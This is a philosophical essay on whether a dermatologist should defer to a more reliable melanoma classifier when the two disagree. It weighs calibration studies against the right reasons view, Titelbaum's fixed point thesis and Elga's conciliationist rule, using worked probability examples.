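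Work on combining human and machine judgments commonly assumes that their errors are independent. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) adopt this assumption as a baseline in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and say that it corresponds to an idealised setting in which neither party has seen the other's answer. But the two can make the same errors even without seeing each other's answers. A melanoma that looks like a harmless freckle can fool both the dermatologist and the classifier, since both judge it by its appearance. This shared difficulty makes the classifier less likely to flag the melanomas that she misses.

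Campagner and colleagues also consider fixed rules for combining the clinician's and the algorithm's verdicts, and point out that the best rule depends on prevalence. One rule diagnoses the disease only when both flag it. That rule would be right for 98.6% of the 10,000 patients above, compared with 90% for the algorithm alone, but it would miss 19 of the 100 sick patients, while the algorithm would miss 5. Declaring everyone healthy would be right 99% of the time but miss all 100. For a rare disease, the share of correct verdicts is therefore a poor measure of how well a rule serves patients.

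*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one American hospital system that had introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 16% of the software's positive findings but only 3% of its negative ones. The arithmetic roughly supports this difference if most of the patients scanned had no clot. But the researchers had no independent diagnosis for each scan, so they couldn't tell whether the radiologists rejected the right findings.

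### When her confidence counts

The formula also holds within any group of cases, as long as a, c and d are the figures for that group. So if a clinician can identify a group in which she is more reliable than the algorithm, she can do better than she would by always deferring to it.

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, give an example in which the groups are known. A clinician judging pain from knee X-rays is correct for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, while an algorithm is correct for 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients. If the two groups are the same size, the clinician and the algorithm are equally reliable overall, and each is right in half of their disagreements. But if their errors are independent within each group, the algorithm is right in 79% of the disagreements about Black patients and 21% of those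 about white patients.

Usually nobody has sorted the cases this way, and the clinician has only her feeling of being sure or unsure. Suppose the clinician who is right 85% of the time feels sure in half her cases and is right in 98% of those, but is right in only 72% of the other half. The algorithm is right 95% of the time in both halves, and the errors are independent within each half. In 1,000 cases, the two disagree 34 times when she feels sure and 151 times when she doesn't. She is right in 72% of the disagreements when she feels sure and 12% when she doesn't.

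In that case, her confidence is a good guide to when she should defer. If she deferred only when unsure, 965 of the 1,000 final diagnoses would be right, compared with 950 if she always deferred.

The example depends on the algorithm doing no better on the cases she finds easy than on the rest, which is doubtful, since a textbook melanoma is easy for the algorithm too. Suppose instead that it is right in 99% of the cases in which she feels sure and in 91% of the rest. Its overall reliability is still 95%, and she is still 98% accurate when she feels sure, but now when she feels sure and the algorithm disagrees, she is right only a third of the time. She needs to know whether she is more reliable than the algorithm when she feels sure, not just whether she is more reliable than usual.

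Overlapping errors also leave less to gain from overruling the algorithm. In the earlier example with a 12% disagreement rate, the clinician was right and the algorithm wrong in 1 case in 100, so even if she always knew when to overrule it, she would add only one correct diagnosis per hundred cases. Under a particular statistical model of confidence, Guo and colleagues derive a threshold of error correlation above which no rule that uses only the two parties' answers and confidence does better than following the more accurate party.

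Grote and Keeling propose that the clinician should defer when her confidence falls below a set level and the algorithm's is high. If both confidence levels are well calibrated, they think this could bring accuracy to about 90% for Black and white patients alike. But the clinician in their example may well be less accurate with Black patients because of a bias she doesn't know about, and then she has no reason to feel less sure with them. Her confidence helps only with errors that come with some sense of difficulty, so it would not help with a hidden error that feels to her like knowledge. The proposal also faces a philosophical objection from the independence principle, under which she should not count confidence that comes from the reasoning in dispute.

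### Does clinicians' confidence track their accuracy?

When a clinician disagrees with an algorithm, her confidence is useful mainly if it has good resolution, which means that it is higher when she is right than when she is wrong. If she reported 85% confidence in every diagnosis and was right 85% of the time, she would be perfectly calibrated, but her confidence wouldn't help her decide when to defer.

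Clinicians' confidence can fall much less than their accuracy when cases get harder. In a study published in 2013, 118 American internists diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. They got 55.3% of the easier ones right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* recently reported the same pattern with mouth lesions. Accuracy was 69.8% on the case participants did best on and 34.9% on the one they did worst on, while average confidence was 7.2 and 6.3.

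More information can widen the gap between a clinician's confidence and her accuracy. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an experiment by Oskamp, who gave clinicians information about one patient in stages. With each stage, their confidence rose substantially but their accuracy rose only modestly. A dermatologist who has examined a mole, questioned the patient and re-examined the mole has reason to suspect that her confidence has grown more than her accuracy.

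*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 33 of which analysed how well confidence matched accuracy. It found that the two often did not match, with clinicians overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others. More experienced clinicians were not consistently better calibrated, although they seemed better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. More than half of the 77 studies used written cases, so the review is weaker evidence about clinicians who have the patient in front of them.

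However, poorly calibrated confidence can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* surveyed trainee anaesthetists, who were underconfident overall but were right on 90.8% of the items they answered with confidence and 63.3% of the others. Most items tested knowledge, though, and a person may find it easier to tell whether she knows a rule than whether she has read an image correctly.

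The link between confidence and accuracy is weaker with images. Ruffle and colleagues asked radiologists to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Each extra point went with five more percentage points of accuracy, when it should have gone with ten. The model was worse in one respect, because its confidence was at the maximum whenever it was wrong. When the researchers gave the model each radiologist's verdict and confidence, its score rose from 82.4% to 84.1%. The radiologists' opinions may have contained something the model had missed, although a difference that small could be chance.

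Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data from 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays to examine whether better-calibrated clinicians also use AI better. The average radiologist was right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. That is about as large as the average gain, but it is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them.

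In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) asked board-certified dermatologists, residents and medical students to choose one of three diagnoses for each of 50 photographs of skin conditions. The board-certified dermatologists were overconfident by 6.3 percentage points on average, but their confidence did help somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When a dermatologist gave a right answer and a wrong answer with different degrees of confidence, she was more confident in the right one about two times in three. Residents were more confident in the right one about six times in ten, and medical students did barely better than chance.

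Dermatologists were also less accurate when they took longer. The board-certified group got 80% of their quickest answers right and 50% of their slowest, probably because subtle images take longer to judge. So a dermatologist who studied a mole for a long time before calling it benign should trust that verdict less than one she reached at a glance, even if she feels equally sure of both.

Cartocci and colleagues recorded confidence for their facial lesions too. On whether a lesion was melanoma, participants were right 78.1% of the time when confident, 65.9% when uncertain and 61.4% when not confident. Confidence was clearly related to accuracy, but possibly not strongly enough to justify overruling an algorithm. If an algorithm were right about 90% of the same lesions and its errors were independent of the participant's, the participant would be right in 28% of disagreements when confident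 and 15% when not confident. On these figures, a clinician should defer even when confident, though more readily when unsure. Experience made little difference to accuracy. Participants who had used a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin lens) for more than eight years were confident in 64.5% of their assessments, compared with 28% for those in their first year, but the two groups were right 71.1% and 71.4% of the time.

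The overall figures don't show how participants did on the melanomas alone. Those with five to eight years of experience recognised only 31% of melanomas when they felt confident, compared with about 52% when they didn't. The group was small, but a plausible explanation is that when a melanoma closely resembles a harmless spot, the dermatologist finds the case easy and confidently judges it harmless. Across all experience levels, the published figures imply that about a fifth of the confident verdicts of "not melanoma" were wrong. About a third of the lesions that participants judged with confidence were melanomas, far more than among the moles in an ordinary clinic. So in an ordinary clinic, a confident verdict of "benign" would be wrong much less often, and a classifier's label of "malignant" would be wrong more often.

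## If her reasoning hides an error, can it tell her what to do?

If the dermatologist and the classifier are as reliable as the example assumes, the classifier is right in about 69% of their disagreements. That figure covers many moles, and she might reply that she has examined this particular one. If she read it correctly, its appearance is still a good reason to call it benign, however often she misreads others.

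The right reasons view turns that reply into a theory. It holds that whoever judged the original evidence correctly should keep her conclusion. In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson describes it as the view that a peer with an irrational opinion should defer to a peer with a rational one. He finds it in Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005).

Kelly considers two people who have the same evidence and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias, but who reach opposite conclusions. He rejects the argument that both should suspend judgement because neither can point to anything that made her more likely to be right. That argument, he says, is based only on what was true before they looked at the evidence. Since then, one of them has read it correctly and the other hasn't, and that is a relevant difference. Each can also think the other has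 misjudged the evidence without thinking her a worse judge in general, just as one chess player can beat another who is equally good.

Kelly also argues that an actual dissenter should worry us no more than a merely possible one, because what matters is how good the dissenter's reasons are or would be. If a tyrant killed everyone who rejected an opinion, the opinion would be no better supported than before. This is plausible for philosophical disputes, where anyone can study the arguments an imaginary opponent would give. It is much less plausible for diagnosing moles, because the label of an actual classifier that is right 90% of the time is evidence even without reasons, whereas the mere possibility of a classifier that calls the mole malignant is no evidence.

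In any case, Kelly doesn't apply his conclusion to disagreements like the dermatologist's. He accepts that people should give considerable weight to the judgement of someone who has more evidence or judges it better, and the classifier is her epistemic superior on moles of this kind. Anyone who thinks she should hold firm even against a superior needs a stronger argument than his.

### The fixed point argument

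Titelbaum offers such an argument in *In Defense of Right Reason* (2012), a draft of his 2015 paper *Rationality's Fixed Point*. He starts from the widely shared idea that it is irrational to hold a belief while believing it irrational to do so. Philosophers call this akrasia, an old word for acting against one's better judgement. The dermatologist would be akratic if she believed both that the mole was benign and that her evidence made it irrational to believe this.

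Titelbaum uses this idea to defend what he calls the fixed point thesis, that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". He restricts the thesis to truths that a person could work out by reasoning alone. If a medical file was misleading, someone can rationally have a false belief about what was in it, but he thinks she can't rationally have a false belief about what a given body of evidence requires her to believe.

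The core of the argument is a proof by contradiction. In terms of the mole, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that the dermatologist's evidence requires her to believe that the mole is benign, but also permits her to believe that this belief is irrational.
2. If she thinks the belief irrational and doesn't hold it, she lacks a belief that her evidence requires.
3. If she thinks the belief irrational and holds it anyway, she is akratic.
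4. Both states are irrational, so her evidence can't permit her to think the belief irrational after all.

Titelbaum gives an example that makes the result easier to accept. Jane knows that two claims are true, and she infers that one of them is false. When someone objects, she replies that a respected authority on reasoning taught her to infer this way. Her belief about how to reason seems as faulty as the inference itself, whoever taught it to her. Titelbaum also points out that standard probability theory already has a similar requirement. It assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth, so by its standard anyone less than certain of a logical truth has made an error.

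But the proof doesn't show that the dermatologist should keep her diagnosis when the classifier disagrees. Perhaps seeing the label changes what her evidence requires, so that she no longer has to believe the mole is benign. To rule this out, Titelbaum needs the wider claim that it is also irrational to be wrong about what other bodies of evidence require, including the evidence she had before she saw the label.

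Titelbaum argues for the wider claim from rules such as "believe what authorities tell you". That rule needs an exception, because an authority might tell someone never to believe authorities. It isn't enough to give each rule an exception that stops it from undermining itself, because rules can also undermine one another. He concludes that every rule needs an exception for claims that contradict the truth about what rationality requires. He thinks it would be arbitrary to limit this exception to claims about the evidence a person has now, because working out what some evidence supports is the same task whether or not the person has that evidence.

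### A thousand experts

Titelbaum applies the thesis to Greg and Ben, who know they are equally good at drawing conclusions from evidence. They work separately on the same arithmetic problem, and Greg gets the right answer while Ben makes a mistake. Titelbaum asks whether Greg should become less sure of his answer after they compare answers.

Many people think that he should, and that he certainly should if 100 people who were better at arithmetic all disagreed with him. Titelbaum uses this case to argue that he shouldn't. If 100 experts could make it rational for Greg to suspend judgement, then a larger number, say 1,000, could make it rational for him to adopt their answer. He would then also believe that the original problem required that answer. Since it required the opposite, he would have a false belief about what his evidence required, which the fixed point thesis rules out. The 1,000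 experts therefore can't make it rational for him to adopt their answer. Since the cases differ only in how many people disagree and how good they are, Titelbaum infers that 100 experts can't make it rational for Greg to suspend judgement, and that Ben can't make it rational for him to budge at all.

The last inference is the weakest. Greg could suspend judgement once 100 experts disagree with him, and he could go no further however many more join them. Someone who suspends judgement has no false belief about what his evidence requires. Titelbaum himself grants that the thesis doesn't imply that a person too bewildered to form an opinion on that question is irrational. It would be odd if the first 100 experts made such a difference and the next 900 made none, but at least as odd if all 1,000 made none.

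Titelbaum admits that his conclusion looks preposterous, and he offers ways to soften it. One is that Greg faces a rational dilemma, in which he goes wrong whether or not he concedes anything to the experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen takes a similar view of Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen. He thinks that no response open to her is fully rational, but that the best one is to become less confident. If that is right, the dermatologist could accept the fixed point thesis and still have good reason to concede something to the classifier.

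### The no-guidance objection

Suppose, though, that the right reasons view is correct and applies to superiors as well as peers. If the dermatologist's reasoning is sound, she is like Greg and should keep her verdict. If it hides an error, she is like Ben. The mole's appearance never supported calling it benign, so she should drop that verdict, and should have done so before the classifier labeled it.

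This is accurate advice, but she can't use it. One can set out the objection as follows:

1. On the right reasons view, she should keep her verdict in the sound case and drop it in the hidden-error case.
2. She has rechecked her reasoning, and nothing she can find shows which case she is in.
3. If what someone should do differs between two cases, a rule that only states the difference can't guide her unless she can tell the cases apart.
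4. So the right reasons view can't guide her here.
5. A good answer to her question, "What should I do now?", must be able to guide her.
6. So the right reasons view isn't a good answer to her question.

In practice, someone who tries to follow the view will keep her verdict in both cases. To apply it, the dermatologist has to ask whether she judged the mole correctly. Whether she did or not, she finds nothing wrong when she rechecks her reasoning, so she concludes that she should hold firm.

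If she and the classifier have the reliabilities in the example and err independently, they disagree about 26 of every 100 moles. She is right about 8 of these and the classifier about 18. If she could follow the right reasons view perfectly, and if each of her wrong verdicts came from an error of reasoning, she would end up right about all 26. If she tries to follow it but cannot find her errors, she keeps all 26 verdicts and is right about 8. If she defers every time, she is right about 18.

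Titelbaum asks how Greg is supposed to know that he is the one who should hold firm. Part of his answer challenges the claim that nothing available to the person shows which case she is in. On his account, evidence can require a conclusion only if the connection is obvious or accessible enough to the person who has the evidence. Before he met Ben, Greg could see that his answer followed from his evidence, and learning Ben's answer doesn't stop him from seeing it.

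This is true of Greg, but Ben also seems to himself to see that his answer follows. The dermatologist can see the mole fully, but she can't tell the experience of reading it correctly from the experience of only seeming to. Also, if evidence requires only what a person can see in it, as the reply implies, then a dermatologist who can't recognise the faint pattern as malignant may not be irrational when she calls the mole benign. The view would then no longer imply that she should drop her verdict because of her hidden error, which was the part of its advice that would have helped the patient.

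### Can a standard be correct if nobody can use it?

Titelbaum's other answer is that the right reasons view was never meant to tell people whether they had reasoned well. He compares it to the principle that if you ought to do something, you ought to take the steps necessary for doing it. This principle doesn't tell you what you ought to do in the first place, but that is no objection to it. Likewise, if Ben wrongly thinks he is the one who reasoned correctly and so holds firm, his second mistake comes from his first, and neither is a fault in the view. Titelbaum also says that he is assessing states of mind for rational flaws, not prescribing what anyone should do.

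We have independent reason to think that rational requirements can be hard to follow. In *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, Schoenfield (2018) imagines someone who knows she is bad at predicting matches she cares about. Half the time wishful thinking makes her too confident, and the other half fear of disappointment makes her not confident enough. She can't expect to reach the degree of confidence her evidence supports, but her wishful predictions are still irrational.

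Weatherson goes further and separates what a person should do from what she should believe about what she should do. In an example that Titelbaum quotes, brilliant professors have taught a student called Frances that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe comes to her door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks Frances should lie, even though she should also believe that lying would be wrong. Titelbaum disagrees, arguing that any reason to trust the professors about what is right is an equally strong reason to act as they advise, which here means not lying.

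The same separation is possible for belief. In the sound case, the dermatologist would go on believing that the mole is benign while also believing that she has probably misread it. This avoids Titelbaum's argument by rejecting its first step, the claim that akrasia is always irrational. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Sophie Horowitz that seems decisive for a working clinician. If the dermatologist keeps her belief about each mole, she can use those beliefs to check her own record. After 26 disagreements in which she had read the moles correctly, she could count 26 cases in which she judged the mole benign and, according to her own beliefs, was right. She would conclude that she was an excellent judge and needn't worry about misreading moles. That conclusion would be unjustified, because no pathologist has examined any of them.

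Titelbaum's more modest reply does succeed in defending the right reasons view as a standard. An exam's answer key is a correct standard for marking even though the candidates can't consult it. Similarly, a senior colleague who later reviews the dermatologist's reasoning and finds the error she couldn't find can rightly say that she should have dropped her verdict. But the dermatologist, like a candidate, needs to know what to do before anyone has checked her work. Titelbaum rejects the demand that the view should guide her, so his reply doesn't answer her question.

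### Two senses of "ought"

Perhaps "should" has two meanings here. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, discusses a doctor, Jill, who must give a patient pill A or pill B. The patient will soon die without treatment, so she has no time for further research. All her evidence suggests that A will cure him and B will kill him, but in fact A will kill him and B will cure him. Objectivists think that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, so Jill ought to prescribe B. Perspectivists think it depends on the facts available to her, so she ought to prescribe A.

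A defender of the right reasons view could similarly say that in one sense the dermatologist ought to do what correct reasoning about the mole supports, and in another she ought to do what makes sense given that she can't tell whether her reasoning was correct. These answers wouldn't conflict, because they would be answers to different questions.

Fox doesn't think that splitting "ought" in this way solves Jill's problem. Jill may know that she ought in one sense to prescribe A and in the other sense not to, but she can give the patient only one pill. To finish deliberating, she needs to know what she ought to do, full stop. Fox mentions a well-known variant in which one pill will cure the patient, another will kill him, and the doctor doesn't know which is which. A third pill will make him much better without curing him. The doctor knows that the third pill isn't the best of the three, yet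 it seems clear that she should prescribe it. A dermatologist who settles on a middling credence that a mole is malignant is in a similar position. She knows that a perfect reader of moles would be more confident one way or the other, but she can't work out from that which way to move her own credence.

The distinction is also less useful to the right reasons view in the dermatologist's case than in Jill's. Jill is wrong about the pills but right that her evidence supports believing A is the cure. On the right reasons view she should therefore believe it, which is also the perspectivist answer. The dermatologist, however, may be wrong about what her own evidence supports. To use the distinction, a defender of the view would have to treat what her evidence supports as another fact outside her perspective. But then what she ought to do from her perspective is no longer what the right reasons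 view recommends, and she needs another theory to work out what it is.

Fox's discussion suggests one limit on the no-guidance objection. His argument against objectivism assumes only that a theory of what we ought to do can sometimes guide us correctly, because critics have rejected the stronger assumption that it always can. The right reasons view passes this weaker test. Greg can write out his sum again, compare it line by line with Ben's and find the slip. The view fails to guide only when no such checks remain. The objection still applies to the dermatologist, because she has no checks left and the classifier provides no working for her to compare with her own.

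### The label as evidence about the mole

Another reply is that the right reasons view does not always require the dermatologist to keep her verdict in the sound case. The view concerns what her evidence supports, and her evidence includes the classifier's label once she has seen it. If she reasons correctly from all her evidence, she may have to change her mind. In *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, Skipper defends the related claim that a person can be certain of what she ought to believe and still be sensitive to evidence that she has gone wrong.

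Greg's case is a misleading model here because his problem was arithmetical. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the probability that 23 × 17 = 391 is 1 on any evidence, so anyone whose beliefs match her evidence must stay certain of it no matter who disagrees. When the evidence is statistical, new information can change what the total evidence supports. Titelbaum also allows that additional evidence can defeat a conclusion in the ordinary way when the original evidence didn't entail it. A mole's appearance makes a diagnosis more or less probable but rarely entails one.

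Suppose that a classifier labels 90% of malignant moles malignant and 90% of benign moles benign, regardless of how they look to a dermatologist. Then the label "malignant" is nine times as likely for a malignant mole as for a benign one. If the mole's appearance, correctly read, made it 80% likely to be benign, the label lowers that probability to 31%. It would lower a probability of 90% to 50%, and one of 99% to 92%. So even a dermatologist who has made no mistake should sometimes side with the classifier, because its label is evidence she didn't have when she read the mole.

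Kelly and Weatherson both argue that after two peers disagree, the evidence includes the original evidence they were judging as well as their verdicts. If the verdicts cancel out, the original evidence favors whoever read it correctly. When one party is more reliable, the verdicts don't cancel out, and the original evidence has to be strong enough to make up the difference if it is to favor the less reliable party.

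These calculations assume that the label adds something to what the dermatologist could in principle have learned from the mole's appearance, but Kelly explains why it might not. An insurance company charges teenagers more because as a group they drive recklessly. If the company knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, it would learn nothing more from her age, and counting her age as well would count the same thing twice. Likewise, if the classifier responds only to features that the dermatologist can also see, its label may add nothing for someone who has weighed those features correctly. But if it detects a pattern that people can't see, the label is new evidence about the mole. Because the classifier is a black box, she may not know which is true.

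She also cannot independently check how strongly the mole's appearance supports "benign". In the hidden-error case, she might think the appearance makes the mole 99% likely to be benign when a correct reading would make it only 40% likely. After taking the label into account, she would arrive at 92% and keep her verdict, although the right answer on her total evidence would be about 7%. This reply makes the right reasons view more sensible, since the view no longer implies that she should always hold firm when she has read the mole correctly. But what she should do on this view still depends on a number she can get only by trusting the disputed reading.

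### Plans to carry out and plans to make

Schoenfield explains why the view can seem both right and useless. Aisha's gauges and maps support one answer to a degree of 0.99. If she succeeds in believing what they support, she will almost certainly be very confident of the truth. If she drops to 0.5 because of her altitude, she gives up that accuracy. So holding firm does better if we compare the two policies by what happens when someone carries them out successfully.

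That comparison leaves out the possibility of failure. In Schoenfield's earlier paper, *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015), a perfectly rational agent programs a robot's responses to evidence before the robot enters the world. The robot will adopt exactly the beliefs the program assigns. The agent should therefore program it to believe whatever the weather data support about rain, even when it also has evidence that its reasoning is faulty, because a fault in the robot doesn't make rain any less likely. Aisha can't program herself like this, so she can only make a plan and try to follow it with a brain that may be short of oxygen.

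Schoenfield illustrates the difference with holidays. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, so going to the moon is the better plan to carry out. But someone who plans a moon holiday will probably spend it moping at home, so camping is the better plan to make. The same distinction applies to plans about what to believe. The expected accuracy of making a plan is

Σ p(t) × A(c(t), t)

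where t ranges over the situations in which she makes the plan, p(t) is the probability of each, c(t) is the set of credences she would actually end up with there, and A measures how close they are to the truth. To find the expected accuracy of carrying out the plan, one replaces c(t) with the credences that the plan prescribes.

For the dermatologist, suppose that the appearance of each mole, correctly read, settles whether it is malignant, and that she is always certain of her own reading. Measure the accuracy of a credence as 1 minus the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the mole is malignant and 0 if it is benign. Across the 26 disagreements in every 100 moles, the average accuracy of three plans is:

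| Plan when they disagree | If she carries it out perfectly | If she makes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Believe what the mole's appearance supports | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Be certain that the classifier is right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Have a credence of 0.69 that the classifier is right | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The right reasons view's plan does best if she carries it out, but worst if she adopts it and only tries to. Each of the other two plans does equally well in both columns because she can follow it just by reading the label. Certainty does worse overall than a credence of 0.69 because it does much worse in the 8 cases in which the classifier is wrong.

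According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horowitz has two objections to judging beliefs by the plans that it is best to make. First, the best plan might not be about belief. Someone might reason more accurately if she planned to eat a sandwich first, but that plan is hardly a principle of rationality. Second, different people may do best with different plans, so the approach can't show in general that people should revise their beliefs when they have evidence of their own errors. The first is a fair objection to a definition of rationality, but it matters less to the dermatologist, who has already examined the mole and wants to know what to believe now. We should expect the differences in the second objection in medicine, because a specialist who is more reliable than the classifier should make a different plan from a resident who is less reliable than it.

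*Best Laid Plans* reports that Robert Steel, who attacks the right reasons view in *Against Right Reason*, shares Schoenfield's doubt about whether we should judge a plan by how accurate a person would be if she succeeded in conforming to it. Steel's own position is more radical than that doubt requires. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS 2015), his dissertation argues that people should match their confidence to what the higher-order evidence alone indicates, whatever the first-order evidence supports. On that view, the dermatologist's credence should depend on how reliable she and the classifier are, and her own reading of this mole should count for nothing beyond the fact that she reached it. But she could admit that she can't use her reading to confirm its own accuracy and still think that a mole that looks plainly harmless to her is less likely to be malignant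 than one she hesitated over.

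## Should she judge herself by her track record instead?

The dermatologist can't check her diagnosis by examining the mole again, but she may know how often diagnoses like hers are right. She could therefore treat her diagnosis and the classifier's label as readings from two instruments with known error rates, the classifier's being lower. What she should believe would then depend on the two track records, not on how convincing she finds her own reasoning.

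Conciliationists take this approach. They hold that a person who disagrees with a peer or superior must move her credence towards theirs. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) breaks the view into four claims. The first is that peers are people who are equally well placed to have accurate beliefs on a question. The second is that nobody may dismiss a peer's dissent by relying on the reasoning that the dissent calls into question. The third is that peers' verdicts deserve equal weight. The fourth is that evidence that someone is unreliable about a question should change what she believes about it.

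Christensen (2018) defends the rule about dismissing dissent, known as the independence principle, in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*. Suppose a friend who is better than you at predicting the weather studies the same data and disagrees with your forecast. Christensen thinks it would be irrational to reply that your friend must have misread the data this time because they support your forecast, even if they do support it. The principle also rules out the dermatologist's arguing that the classifier must be wrong because the mole is benign. She could make that argument just as easily if she had misread the mole.

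Christensen distinguishes relying on a piece of reasoning from relying on facts about it, so she may still be able to count her confidence even though it comes from the disputed reasoning. In an example he takes from two critics of the principle, you sit an exam that contains decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. You are about to choose C when you notice that it is a decoy, so you choose A, and then you learn that an equally good friend chose C. You can stay confident because someone who notices a decoy that another person has chosen is usually right, which you could have said before seeing the question.

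Christensen then changes the exam so that half the apparent decoys are correct. In the past, when you thought your friend had fallen for a decoy, your friend was right as often as you were. Your mathematical reasoning is the same, but now it would be wrong to dismiss your friend's answer. So it was your record at spotting decoys that justified your confidence on the original exam. Similarly, the dermatologist may count her feeling sure, or her belief that a surgeon's ink has misled the classifier, as evidence that she is right if she has reason to think that clinicians in that position usually are.

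### Elga's rule for weighing an adviser

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a general rule for when an adviser disagrees with you. You should think you are as likely to be right as you would have expected to be in a disagreement of this sort, setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question. The circumstances of the disagreement count, such as how much coffee each of you has drunk and how confident each of you was. The detailed steps of your reasoning don't count, because you would have to think the question through again to assess them.

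If half of all moles like this one were malignant, and the dermatologist and the classifier were as reliable on malignant moles as on benign ones, she would have a 31% chance of being right when they disagree. Her credence that the mole is malignant should then be 0.69. But the circumstances include how common malignancy is. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, gives the formula for an instrument that is equally reliable whichever answer is true. If p is the probability that a mole is benign before the reading and r is the instrument's reliability, then after a reading of "benign" the probability is:

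pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

Suppose that only one mole in ten is malignant, so p is 0.9. The dermatologist's own verdict, with r at 0.8, raises the probability that this mole is benign to about 97%. If the classifier's errors are independent of hers, its label lowers that probability to 80%. She should still think the mole is probably benign, but the chance that it is malignant has risen from about 3% to 20%. If she learned that she did no better than chance on moles of this sort, r would be 0.5, her verdict would make no difference, and the label would lower the probability that the mole is benign to 50%. Elga's rule therefore sets her credence that a mole is benign, which can be above or below 50%, so it doesn't always require her to defer.

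Elga argues for the rule with a case like Horowitz's, in which someone checks her record against her own beliefs. Suppose two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races disagree about 100 of them. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time, she could conclude that she was much the better judge without learning who won any of the races. Elga finds this conclusion absurd, even if the friend is the better judge.

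He adds that a similar argument rules out giving oneself too little weight. A dermatologist who assumed that the classifier was right in every disagreement would soon have an apparently perfect record for it, but she would have no more evidence for that record than the friend has for her own.

### When the adviser is a superior

When two peers disagree on a yes-or-no question, Elga's rule leaves each of them undecided. Under the same rule, a clinician who disagrees with a superior should think the superior's answer more likely than her own. Elga defines a superior as someone you think is more than 50% likely to be right if the two of you disagree. In *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors*, Frances (2012) describes a more impressive superior named Smith, a genius who has all your evidence and more, and has thought about the question for much longer. Frances says the case for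 losing confidence seems even more compelling with Smith than with a peer.

The classifier is a superior only in Elga's sense, because it lacks some of the dermatologist's evidence. Elga argues that if your weather forecaster knows everything you know and more, you should adopt her probability of rain. But if you have secretly been seeding the clouds, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew that. A dermatologist can't do this with a classifier that accepts only a photograph, because she can't tell it that the mole has doubled in size since the spring. She has to judge for herself how much difference that makes.

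Frances also argues that you may sometimes keep your view when someone more reliable disagrees, because enough other people agree with you. Suppose 200 people of roughly equal ability add up the same list of numbers. You and 191 others get 540, but a friend who is obviously better at arithmetic gets 530. Frances thinks you can reasonably keep your answer, since a mistake by your friend is more likely than the same mistake by 192 people.

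A second opinion could help the dermatologist if it is independent of hers. Suppose again that half of such moles are malignant, and that a colleague who is also right 80% of the time independently calls this one benign. The probability that it is malignant falls from 69% to 36%, and a second such colleague would lower it to 12%. But if all three learned from the same teacher to read a certain faint pattern as harmless, the colleagues would agree with her about a mole with that pattern whether or not she was right, so the probability would stay at 69%.

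### What it costs her when she is right

Elga's rule depends only on facts that the dermatologist can know in either case: what each party said, how reliable each is, and the circumstances. She can therefore follow the same advice in the sound case and the hidden-error case, so the no-guidance objection to the right reasons view does not apply to Elga's rule. But in the sound case, she gives up, or holds less firmly, a conclusion that her evidence supported by following the rule. With the reliabilities in the example, she is right in about 8 of the 26 disagreements that arise in every 100 moles.

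The loss can be strange as well as serious. In Christensen's *Rationality for the Self-Aware* (2021), a pilot called Amelia passes the time with a puzzle. A reliable friend has told her that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola both were. Amelia correctly works out that Karla was born in May only if Layla was. Then she sees from her altimeter that she is probably short of oxygen, which would impair this sort of reasoning.

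Christensen thinks she should become less confident of her conclusion. But she has no new reason to doubt what her friend told her, so she will be surer of the premises than of something they logically entail, which violates probability theory. As with Aisha, he thinks losing confidence is her best response, but an imperfect one. In his earlier paper, Christensen discusses another oddity, that the same fact can bear on one person's belief and not on another's. If one dermatologist has been awake for 36 hours and her colleague has slept well, her lack of sleep is a reason for her to doubt her reading of a mole, but not for him to doubt his.

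The cost seems to me acceptable for a clinician.

 

Doctors already accept the same drawback when they use tests. A good blood test is sometimes wrong, and a doctor who trusts it then gives up a true belief. But she would do worse if she trusted only the results that fitted her expectations.

### Does the rule throw away the evidence?

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two people who have the same evidence for a hypothesis. One gives it a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. If each gives the other's opinion as much weight as their own, both move to 0.5. They would do so whatever the evidence supported. Kelly objects that their opinions have completely "swamped" the evidence. A bystander who knew only their opinions might reasonably settle on 0.5, but these two also have the evidence.

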